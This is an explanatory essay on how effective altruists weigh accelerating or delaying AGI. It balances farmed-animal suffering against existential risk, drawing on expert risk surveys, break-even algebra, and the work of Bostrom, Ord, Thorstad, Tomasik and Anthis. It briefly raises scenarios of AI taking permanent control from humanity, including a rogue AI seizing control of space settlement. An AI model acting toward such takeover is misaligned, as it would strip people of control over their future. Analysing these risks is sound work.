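# Accelerating AGI or reducing its risks: how effective altruists weigh animal suffering against catastrophe

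## The choice between speed and safety, and what it means for animals

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, with evidence and argument, where a given amount of money or labour does the most good. They compare moral problems by how many individuals each one harms, how badly, and how much one more donation or researcher would change, and they call this cause prioritisation. Two causes that have long ranked high in the movement are the suffering of farmed animals and the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. A donor could usually support one without hindering the other. The prospect of artificial general intelligence makes that harder, because when it arrives may matter a great deal to both.

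Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that humans can do, though people disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. Cybernews, a technology publication, surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that handles a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of them said such a system already exists, and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build one. AGI is distinct from transformative AI, which is AI that affects society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, by whatever means, and from superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field.

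Someone who cares about animals might want AGI soon because it could help replace factory farming. Factory farming, which raises animals in crowded, industrial conditions, persists mostly because it keeps costs low. Cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells without raising and killing an animal, could undercut it on price if the remaining technical problems were solved. AGI might solve them in a few years, where human scientists would need decades. If so, accelerating AGI (acting so that it arrives earlier than it otherwise would) would spare a year's worth of farmed animals for each year gained.

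The same person might also want AGI later. A delay is any act that makes AGI arrive later than it otherwise would, and a pause is a delay that governments or companies agree on or enforce. One reason for delay is that alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, may need more time than a race between companies allows. If alignment fails badly enough, the result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. Another reason concerns animals directly. A powerful AI could bring about lock-in, fixing values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them, and most people today still accept factory farming.

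### How many animals a year of delay concerns

People killed about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, compiled the figures from United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) data. The total was about 1.85% higher than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than sheep, pigs and cows combined.

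The eleven-digit figure is less precise than it looks. Some countries report late or not at all for some species. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* also points out that the FAO's count leaves out deaths during production, such as the male chicks killed by the egg industry. The true figure for land animals is therefore probably somewhat higher.

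Fish are much harder to count because the FAO records them by weight. The researchers Alison Mood and Phil Brooke convert the tonnage into individuals by assuming an average weight for each kind of fish, so their ranges are wide. Using 2022 data, BusinessDay reports that 211 to 339 million farmed fish are killed a day, or roughly 77 to 124 billion a year. The low figure comes from the Sentience Institute, a think tank, and the high one from Mood and Brooke. Mood and Brooke put wild-caught fish at 3 to 6 billion a day, or roughly 1.1 to 2.2 trillion a year. Sentient Media's *how many animals are killed for food every day* gives a low estimate of 1.2 trillion a year for all species, and compares it with the estimated 117 billion humans who have ever lived.

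Wild fish make up most of any such total, but their problem is somewhat different because nobody raises them in confinement, and a cheap substitute for chicken would not help them unless it also replaced fish. The argument about AGI mainly concerns farmed animals. The Sentience Institute estimates that 74% of the world's farmed land animals live on factory farms. Green Queen, a news site that covers alternatives to meat, puts the corresponding number at 23 billion animals at any one time.

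For weighing a delay, 23 billion is a more useful number than 88 billion. Chickens reared for meat live only for weeks, so a year's slaughter takes in several flocks that occupied the same sheds one after another. If 23 billion animals are on factory farms at any given moment, then one more year of factory farming means about 23 billion more animal-years spent in those conditions, before farmed fish come into it. (How bad an animal-year is, and whether a hen's counts for as much as a pig's, is a further question that no census can answer.)

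### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

No AI has ever caused an existential catastrophe, so every probability assigned to one is a judgement.

The largest recent collection of such judgements comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It sent out its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the main question, which has stayed the same between rounds: "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? The median answer in the new round was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at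 least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

In the 2023 round the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The doubling of the median to 10% could reflect only a modest shift in opinion, since people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and the mean barely changed. The wording of the question affects the results about as much as the year does. AI Impacts assigns its question variants at random, one of them limited to the next hundred years, and its *FAQ* on methods reports that in 2023 the variants already produced medians of either 5% or 10%. The published report on that round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, therefore gives a range, with between 38% and 51% of respondents putting the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, depending on the question.

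The survey's respondents may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. With a response rate of 10%, worried or irritated researchers could be over-represented. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues it sampled.

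Smaller surveys from 2026 show wide disagreement. In the Cybernews survey, more than four in ten of the 103 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts a similar question, about extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control before 2050. Three professors of mathematics at Chalmers University of Technology answered 60 to 80%, others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and another group said that nobody knows enough to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. People who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% beforehand, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public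 Event*, which attributes the gap between their answers and the researchers' partly to self-selection.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. The models' estimates are not independent, because developers train them on much of the same text, presumably including reports of the earlier surveys.

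The 10% figure is also used for other outcomes. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative for a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if developers and governments add no further safeguards. Catastrophic harm here meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which would be terrible but very far short of the end of humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which seems to be the underlying paper, also shows how scattered the experts' worries were. Each expert picked three top concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24, and only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

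The most relevant forecasts for someone considering delay compare faster and slower AI progress. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. By 2050, the figures are 1% and 5%. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that fast progress adds to the danger by leaving policy and society less time to adapt.

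That gives some support to the idea that slower is safer, but it does not measure what a deliberate delay would achieve. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, for whatever reason, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans. Pausing development for two years and then resuming it might improve safety much less than the difference between those scenarios suggests.

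None of these questions was written with animals in mind. Human extinction would end factory farming. A permanent loss of human control might or might not, depending on the goals of the AI systems in control, and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most consumers of farmed animal products alive. Anyone who uses a survey figure in an argument about animals has to say which of these outcomes it refers to.

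### When a delay is worth its cost

A little algebra shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose AGI could arrive now or D years from now, and waiting lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by Δp. Let V be the value of a future without a catastrophe minus the value of a future with one, both counted from the end of the delay. Then the expected benefit of waiting is Δp·V.

The cost depends on what would have happened to the animals in the meantime. Let S be the badness of one year of factory farming, and q the chance that farming ends when AGI arrives. If AGI comes now, there is a probability q that the next D years are free of factory farming. If it comes later, those D years contain factory farming for certain. So waiting adds q·D years of it in expectation, with a badness of q·D·S. Delay is better when

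**Δp·V > q·D·S**

or, after dividing both sides by Δp, when V exceeds (q·D/Δp)·S. This is the break-even condition.

The condition treats S as constant, although the number of animals has been rising. It assumes that nothing else would end factory farming during the delay, and it leaves out the harm to humans from waiting, such as deaths from diseases that AGI might have cured. It also holds q fixed, but q might rise if campaigners used the extra years to change attitudes to animals. The gain could then be far larger than D years of farming, because a farming system that survived the arrival of AGI might last a very long time.

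Two cases, both with q = 0.5, show how the condition behaves. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real pause.

- One year of delay removes one percentage point of risk. The benefit is 0.01·V and the cost is 0.5 × 1 × S, so the delay pays if V exceeds 50·S.
- Five years of delay remove a tenth of a percentage point. The benefit is 0.001·V and the cost is 0.5 × 5 × S, so the delay pays if V exceeds 2,500·S.

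The one-year delay is worth it if avoiding the catastrophe matters more than preventing fifty years of factory farming at today's scale. For the five-year delay, the threshold is 2,500 years. With 23 billion land animals on factory farms, the shorter delay would mean about 11.5 billion more animal-years of factory farming in expectation, and the longer one 57.5 billion. Conversely, bringing AGI forward by a year while adding one percentage point of risk is worth it only if avoiding the catastrophe matters less than preventing fifty years of factory farming (V < 50·S).

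Effective altruists disagree mostly about three quantities in this condition, and the surveys provide evidence on only part of one.

The safety case for delay depends on Δp, the amount of risk a delay would remove, rather than on the total risk. If waiting could not lower a 10% chance of catastrophe at all, Δp would be zero and there would be no safety case for delay. Someone who starts from 10% and thinks a one-year delay would lower the risk by one percentage point is claiming that a single year removes a tenth of the total risk, which is quite a strong claim about what researchers and governments would do with the time. Δp could even be negative if careful developers waited while careless ones carried on. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey disagreed about the best pace. Asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34%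 chose faster than the current pace, 29% the current pace and 34% slower, as Portfolio reports. In the much smaller Cybernews survey, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and a further 15.7% wanted a temporary halt.

People disagree about q, the probability that AGI would end factory farming. If q is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the thresholds in the two cases fall to 10·S and 500·S, and the animal case for hurrying is only one-fifth as strong. Forecasts of q differ at least that much, and they depend on how far cheap technology alone can displace an industry supported by habit and law.

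People who agree on every fact can still disagree about V. Those who hold a person-affecting view think that an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular individuals, often those who exist now. The narrowest version excludes future generations from V. It also excludes nearly all the animals from S, since most of the chickens that a delay would harm have not hatched yet, so the view helps the case for speed less than it may seem to. Suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, also lowers V, especially for people who worry about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth so far. If a surviving humanity would cause more misery than it prevented, V could be negative, and then no reduction in the risk of catastrophe could justify even one extra year of factory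 farming. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main concern, or the main concern, when choosing what to do, raises V. Many of its defenders think V is so astronomically large that a threshold of 2,500·S is negligible by comparison.

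## Why early longtermists put safety before speed (from 2003)

The very large estimates of V go back to *Astronomical Waste*, a short article in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) calculated how much value humanity loses for every year it delays settling space. He argued that such a large loss was a reason to put safety first, although it looked like a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. He wrote nothing in the article about farmed animals and very little about AI, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

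### How many lives a delay costs

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. A future civilisation might build computers around each star and run simulated minds on them. He assumes that one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once. If each life lasts a century, a century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second of delay.

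Bostrom also gives a lower estimate for anyone who doubts that a simulation can be a person. If each star supports ten billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and every second of delay would still mean losing more than ten trillion lives. He assumes these lives would be worth living, since most people think current lives usually are.

He addresses the argument mainly to utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, but it also works for others who add up value across individuals and don't value a good less because it comes later. On any such view, bringing settlement forward by one second seems to do more good than almost any charity could.

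### Why survival outweighs speed

A delay loses only a small part of the future, whereas an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. If the future would last T years, with about the same value in each, then each year of delay loses one year's worth of value. Reducing the risk by Δp saves, in expectation, Δp × T years' worth, so it is worth waiting up to Δp × T years to do so. If T is a billion years and Δp is one percentage point, that is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years, or ten million years. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years, and he notes that any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

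The number of lives lost per second drops out of this comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally. Only the length of the future matters. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should simply minimise existential risk, and Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defended a rule he calls maxipok, which tells people to maximise the chance of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. His definition of such a catastrophe refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which leaves room for the claim that AI successors could carry on civilisation. (People now often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from never settling space at all, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out, although Bostrom coined it for the cost of delay.)

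When the cost of waiting is factory farming, the size of the future population matters again, because it affects only one side. Write V as T·v, where v is the value of an average future year. The break-even condition becomes

**Δp·T·v > q·D·S**

Suppose q is 0.5 and D is one year, and assume at first that an average future year is only as good as a year of factory farming is bad, so v = S. If the future lasts a billion years, the delay does more good than harm when it lowers the risk by more than one in two billion.

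Bostrom's lower population estimate makes the threshold far smaller. His 10²³ people outnumber the 23 billion animals now on factory farms by about four trillion to one. If a year of good human life is as good as a year on a factory farm is bad, the delay needs to lower the risk by only about one in 10²². A five-year delay multiplies that threshold by five, but it remains tiny. This assumes that V is positive, which people who doubt that human survival is good for animals would dispute.

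80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* makes a similar argument without astronomical estimates. As long as civilisation survives, people have the chance to solve their other problems, and extinction ends that chance. If factory farming lasts five years longer than necessary, people can still end it afterwards. That doesn't help the animals who live and die in those five years. In this calculation, their suffering counts in full but is outweighed by what extinction would destroy.

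### If only people alive now count

Bostrom made an exception for person-affecting views. On these views, nobody is worse off for never having been born, so extinction is bad mainly because it cuts short existing people's lives. He estimated that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years in all. He thought this comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else.

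Speed matters on a person-affecting view because some people alive now might live long enough to benefit from settling space. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs, such as a way to halt ageing, below 1%. Anyone who lived to see them might gain billions of years of subjective life, which could make even a 1% chance enormously valuable. People who die first gain nothing, so someone with this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom returned to this problem in a 2026 paper on timing.

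This exception does little for farmed animals, even on versions of the view that count future individuals. Bostrom notes that almost any action with large effects on the future changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, and therefore which people come to exist, so it usually makes no future person better or worse off. Such an action also changes which chickens come to exist, so it usually makes no future chicken better or worse off either.

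Animal suffering counts for much more if someone ignores the far future for another reason, such as distrust of long-range forecasts, but still considers the animals of the next few years. With Bostrom's figures, removing one percentage point of extinction risk saves 2.4 billion years of human life in expectation. If q is 0.5, a one-year delay adds about 11.5 billion animal-years on factory farms. A delay that removes one percentage point of risk is then justified only if a year of human life matters nearly five times as much as a year on a factory farm. Many people would accept that ratio, but some effective altruists would not, and they would need to know how much risk the delay removes.

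### When faster progress adds lasting value

Bostrom's calculation treats the end of the future as a fixed date, set by the stars, so a late start leaves less time. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines what happens when that date can move. He draws the future as a curve whose height is the value of humanity at each moment, so the area under the curve is the total value. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve one year to the left.

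If the date of humanity's end is fixed, advancing progress by one year means skipping a year at today's level and gaining an extra year at the final level. The net gain is the value of a final year minus the value of a present one. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, a one-year advance is worth nine present years. If life at the end is about as good as it is now, the advance adds almost nothing. The gain is the same whether the future lasts a million years or a billion, though a longer future might reach a higher final level.

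Progress might also bring extinction closer. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord imagines a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after someone discovers it. Advancing all progress by a year would bring both the discovery and extinction forward by a year. Humanity would go through the same history, minus one year at today's level. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

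Ord does not try to settle which kind of end is more likely, but he points out that uncertainty can favour progress. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance that the end is fixed is enough for an advance to break even.

Factory farming complicates this result. Ord's curve is meant to measure the value of humanity, not all value in the universe, as he explained in an exchange about animals on the forum post *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*. If someone adds farmed animals to the curve and concludes that their suffering outweighs everything good in human life today, then the present year has negative value, and skipping it is a benefit even if humanity's end also comes a year sooner. This is the animal case for speed in Ord's terms. But the benefit is limited to avoiding about one bad year for each year gained, however long the future lasts, whereas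 the benefit of a better chance of survival grows with the length of the future. In Ord's example of a species with a million years ahead of it, a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving near-term risks, and he thinks the improvement in survival looks much more achievable.

In the forum's *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters*, Ord concludes that work on progress competes best with reducing risk when it advances some areas relative to others, because that can change where humanity ends up. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had similarly distinguished speeding up development from changing the course of history, which he calls a trajectory change. Thomas Edison's invention of the light bulb mostly sped up development, because someone else would have invented it later. Drafting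 the United States Constitution was a trajectory change, because the document could easily have been different, and it still shapes policy.

Ending factory farming could be either a head start or a lasting change. If cheap cultivated meat is coming anyway, an AGI that delivers it ten years early prevents only ten years of factory farming. If values are about to lock in, improving attitudes to animals beforehand could spare animals for as long as the future lasts. Ord mentions a permanent improvement in the welfare of animals on Earth as a change whose value grows with the length of the future. Unlike a head start, such a change could rival humanity's survival in importance.

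Beckstead used the distinction to criticise Bostrom. He agreed that the far future matters most, but he saw no proof that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve it, since smaller trajectory changes might be cheaper or more neglected. Bostrom replied that existential risk already includes getting permanently stuck in a very bad state. He added that the concept is most useful if most possible futures are either very good or very bad, and that many good civilisations might approach the best outcome over time. Beckstead considered this last point the crux. He thought that without high confidence in such convergence, the size of the future alone was not enough reason to put existential risk first. For animals, convergence would require that people who now accept factory farming eventually give it up.

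### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Multiplying probability by value can favor actions that are very unlikely to succeed. Bostrom (2013) imagines a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation, although the chance that it makes any difference is one in 100 million. Many people would rather save a million lives for certain. David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) lists several ways to resist such gambles, including risk aversion and the rejection of "fanaticism", the willingness to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

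The objection has less force against a large pause in AI development than against Bostrom's example. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10%, and someone who expects a pause to reduce it by one percentage point is not relying on a tiny probability. A single donor has only a tiny chance of making the difference, but this is also true of a donor who tries to bring AGI forward for the sake of animals, so the objection does not favour speed.

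It is more doubtful that the future will be long. To last a billion years, humanity would have to escape every danger it meets, but Thorstad argues that longtermists often value escaping one as if that guaranteed its survival for the whole period. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to cut its extinction risk to between one and two in a million per century, while many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the expected number of future lives would fall from Bostrom's 10¹⁶ to four billion.

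The weight of animal suffering in the break-even condition then changes greatly. The table applies Thorstad's constant risk levels to the two example delays, with q set to 0.5. The last two columns show the smallest value an average future year must have for the delay to be worthwhile, as a multiple or fraction of S, the badness of a year of factory farming.

| Extinction risk per century after AGI | Expected further years | One-year delay removing 1 percentage point | Five-year delay removing 0.1 percentage points |
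|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 400 | S/8 | 6.25 × S |
| 1% | 9,900 | about S/200 | about S/4 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | about S/2,000 | about S/40 |
| None for a billion years | 1,000,000,000 | S/20,000,000 | S/400,000 |

If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, Bostrom's reasoning makes a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival worth four years of delay, rather than ten million. The five-year delay is then worthwhile only if an average future year is more than six times as good as a year of factory farming is bad.

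Thorstad also doubts the future population will be large. He cites the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who calculate that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. People kill that many land animals in about three to four months. Their projection assumes current trends continue and leaves out digital minds, so it may be a poor guide to a world with AGI.

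*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the assumption that risk stays constant. The risks from asteroids and nuclear weapons add up for as long as people are exposed to them, but superintelligence may be a danger that humanity faces only once, when it arrives. A benign superintelligence might even remove the other dangers. The post puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. Even 5% of a billion years is 50 million years, so one percentage point of survival is worth a delay of 500,000 years. When a commenter asked why the figure was not 0.5% or 50%, the author said it was a subjective judgement.

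In a forum discussion, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance that risk soon falls to a very low level can restore astronomical value on many assumptions. If that chance is 5%, the length of the future is enough to justify caution. But if it is one in a million, a billion-year future adds only a thousand years in expectation, and the case for caution has to rely on vast populations in space, which brings back the objection to long shots. Thorstad removes a few zeroes from the estimate with each objection and sees what remains. This weakens the case only a little if lasting safety has a 5% chance, but a lot if the chance is one in a million.

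### The risks of waiting

Bostrom's arithmetic doesn't show that a delay would make AGI safer. A large V makes any change in risk more important, whether the risk rises or falls. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a pause would remove one percentage point of risk and a 40% chance that it would add one, perhaps because less careful developers would take the lead. On average the pause removes 0.2 percentage points, which is still enough to outweigh the extra factory farming if the future is long. If the chances are even, the average is zero, and the extra factory farming makes the pause worse on balance however large V is.

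Ord's work suggests that a delay is useful only if it holds back the dangerous technology while safety research, institutions or moral attitudes move ahead. If everything stops together, including alignment research, the same dangerous moment comes later. Ord accepts that this reasoning might favour delaying technological, economic and scientific progress while boosting moral and institutional progress.

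A year without AGI is another year in which a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen, and if AGI would have prevented it, the delay is partly to blame. Ord accepts that an advance that skips a year of such danger can be worthwhile even when it also brings later risks forward. When someone on the Progress Forum asked for answers to his critique, the reply in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* cited Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's work on economic growth and existential risk. Ord describes their model as a promising way to cover the cases between a one-time danger and one that lasts as long as people are exposed to it.

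How much this matters depends on the size of the risks that AGI would remove. Ord puts natural extinction risk below one in 1,000 per century, or at most about 0.001 percentage points per year of waiting. Risks that people create are probably much larger. If AGI would remove non-AI risks of 2% per century, waiting five years would add about 0.1 percentage points of risk, which cancels the benefit of the five-year delay in the table. The one-year delay would add only 0.02 percentage points, compared with its benefit of one percentage point. If AGI would not change those non-AI risks, waiting for it would not add to them.

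## Why counting animals can change the value of human survival (2010s onward)

Bostrom's case for caution works only if V is positive, meaning that a future with humanity is better than one without it. He assumed that most future people would have lives worth living. During the 2010s, several effective altruists who worried about animals pointed out that animals would live in that future too. Humans already keep tens of billions of animals on farms and do very little for the far larger number in the wild. If they carried those habits into space, a long future could contain more misery than happiness, and preventing extinction might do harm.

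### What humans might spread through space

Tomasik (2011) made an early version of the argument in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay he revised until 2019. He estimated about a 70% chance that space settlement would cause more suffering than it prevented. That figure leaves out happiness, which he thinks settlement would plausibly also increase, so a classical utilitarian could accept the estimate and still favor settling space.

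Some of Tomasik's scenarios involve animals. Settlers might terraform planets, making them habitable for life from Earth, or enthusiasts might send out capsules to seed life across the galaxy. Either project could create new populations of wild animals, and most of these animals would die in pain soon after birth. Scientists might also simulate evolution on many kinds of planet in enough detail that the simulated animals felt pain. In other scenarios, which involve no animals, an advanced AI might run huge numbers of small learning programs that work enough like the pain circuits in a brain to suffer. Tomasik calls these programs suffering subroutines.

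Settlement could relieve suffering too. David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for probes that would help wild animals on other planets. Tomasik answers that nobody has found any such animals, and that even a civilisation devoted to rescuing them would probably increase suffering overall. Life on a planet's surface captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more could support far more minds than biology ever has, and total suffering would rise unless hardly any of them suffered. On Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ simulated minds, if one in a million suffered badly, there would be 10³² suffering minds at any one time.

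Some people expect a superintelligence to discover the moral truth and act on it. Tomasik doubts that such a truth exists, and he doesn't think knowing it would be enough to make a superintelligence act on it, since plenty of brilliant people know how farmed animals suffer and still eat meat.

### Better values or better odds of survival

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, applied this kind of doubt to cause prioritisation. In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* (2018), he distinguished population risks, which could reduce the number of future individuals, from quality risks, which could make their lives worse. Most longtermists worked on population risks, above all extinction caused by AI. He preferred to work on quality risks by widening the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take seriously.

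He doesn't expect factory farming as it now exists to last into the far future, because raising animals is an inefficient way to make food. He worries more about digital minds that can suffer but have no face or voice to attract sympathy, such as a sophisticated program for mining asteroids. Powerful beings might use such minds as workers, experimental subjects or entertainment. He put the chance that the moral circle never expands to include all sentient beings at roughly 5 to 30%, and said the estimate relied heavily on intuition.

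Anthis thought that the expected value of the far future was close to zero. Preventing extinction replaces an empty future with whatever future humanity creates, whereas better values could replace a terrible future with a wonderful one. If the worst futures are as bad as the best are good, the gap between the worst and the best is twice the gap between an empty future and the best. He gave this twofold difference little weight, since causes often differ by factors of ten or a thousand, and put more weight on neglectedness. The Sentience Institute was the only effective altruist organisation he knew of that was explicitly committed to widening the moral circle for the sake of the far future, while several were committed to AI alignment. He thought the strongest argument against his position was that technical research may be easier than changing society.

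In a follow-up, *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) scored more than a dozen arguments about whether human expansion into space would be good, then combined his scores and other people's in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how the total varies with the scores and the method of combining them, so they are not probabilities of good and bad futures.

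Much of the disagreement is about what factory farming shows about human intentions. Optimists argue that people mostly want good things and that technology gives them more control. On this view, factory farming is a side effect of wanting cheap food, and people will drop it once they can get that food another way. But as Anthis points out, people could end factory farming now and choose not to. If indifference is enough to sustain an industry this cruel, more control may not help those the powerful don't care about.

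The main reply, Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), concludes that reducing extinction risk is good on balance. It grants that the answer isn't obvious, because future people might have terrible lives or humane values might have little influence. Anthis objects that it considers only a small part of the evidence. In a related dispute over space settlement, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* accepts that planners should consider s-risks, but warns that people could take the pessimists too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

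### How many of the future's inhabitants are animals

Academic philosophers have also taken up the question. In *Moral circle expansion*, published in *Futures*, Anthis and Paez (2021) made a version of the case for widening moral concern. Browning and Veit (2025) begin *Longtermism and Animals* by noting that vertebrates alone outnumber humans by about 100,000 to one, mostly because of fish. The oceans today hold at least as many vertebrates as one low estimate of the number of future people, 10¹⁵. If longtermists care about future people because there will be so many of them, the same reasoning applies to animals, unless each animal counts for almost nothing.

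The philosopher Christian Tarsney had left animals out of his calculations because he thought that the effects of longtermist projects on them were very unclear, and that including them would probably change his results by a factor of no more than 10 to 100. Browning and Veit reject both reasons. They think the future of animals is no harder to forecast than the future of humans. People might leave animals behind when they settle space, but settlers might also farm them for protein, and a terraformed planet would soon contain a great many animals.

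A large number of animals makes V larger in magnitude but doesn't determine whether it is positive. Browning and Veit think most factory-farmed animals probably have lives worse than no life at all, but they doubt that suffering outweighs good experiences in the wild. (Their claim that almost 75% of land vertebrates live on farms is probably too high, since they seem to divide the number slaughtered in a year by the number alive at one time.) They would like the future to contain fewer animals with bad lives and more with good ones. They conclude that longtermists should give animals much more weight than they do now, though projects aimed at humans might still turn out best in many cases.

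### When survival has little value

Under the break-even condition, a delay is worthwhile if Δp·V > q·D·S. The table shows what happens as V falls, again assuming that a one-year delay removes one percentage point of extinction risk and that q is 0.5.

| Value of survival (V) | Effect of the lower extinction risk | Effect of longer farming | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000·S | +10·S | −0.5·S | +9.5·S |
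| 50·S | +0.5·S | −0.5·S | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5·S | −0.5·S |
| −1,000·S | −10·S | −0.5·S | −10.5·S |

If V is zero, lowering extinction risk adds no value and the delay only prolongs factory farming. If V is negative, the delay also does harm by making survival more likely, and the more it lowers the risk, the more harm it does. In the last row, the extra year of farming accounts for less than a twentieth of the loss, so how soon AGI could end factory farming hardly matters to the argument there.

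V can be negative even if good futures are much more likely than terrible ones. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, has a 60% chance of a good future, a 10% chance of a terrible one and a 30% chance of one with zero value. Let G be the value of the good future. If the terrible future is as bad as the good one is good, the average is 0.6·G − 0.1·G, or 0.5·G. If it is seven times as bad, the average is 0.6·G − 0.7·G, or −0.1·G. Anthis finds such an imbalance plausible because he thinks a given amount of energy could produce suffering that far outweighs the best happiness it could produce.

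However, V is the difference between a future with humanity and one without it, so a bleak view of humanity isn't enough to make V negative. If humans died out, wild animals would probably remain. Earth could stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and some of the higher estimates put the number of sentient animals alive at any time at about 10¹⁸, according to *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*. The post also cites a very cautious estimate by Tomasik that human activity may have reduced the number of wild animals by around 5 or 10%. If humanity's disappearance added even 5% to a population of 10¹⁸, there would be about two million more wild animals for every animal now on a factory farm. Nearly all of them would be invertebrates, and nobody knows whether most invertebrates can suffer.

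The effect might also be the opposite, or last much longer than humanity. *Long run human impact on wild animal suffering* argues that mass extinctions often leave ecosystems less productive for millions of years, so the damage humans do now may reduce the number of insects and similar animals long afterwards. If those animals mostly have bad lives, that damage is a benefit, a conclusion many environmentalists would find repugnant.

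Aliens could settle the same region of space if humans did not. Tomasik gives an example in which settlement by aliens has a value of −1 and settlement by compassionate humans −0.5. He supposes there is a 50% chance that other forces, such as a rogue AI, take control of settlement from Earth and make it as bad as settlement by aliens. The expected value of settlement from Earth is then 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75, so it is better than leaving space to others only if the chance that aliens would settle it instead is above 75%. He finds it hard to be that confident, though he admits that other assumptions could reverse the result.

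### Two ways for farming to end

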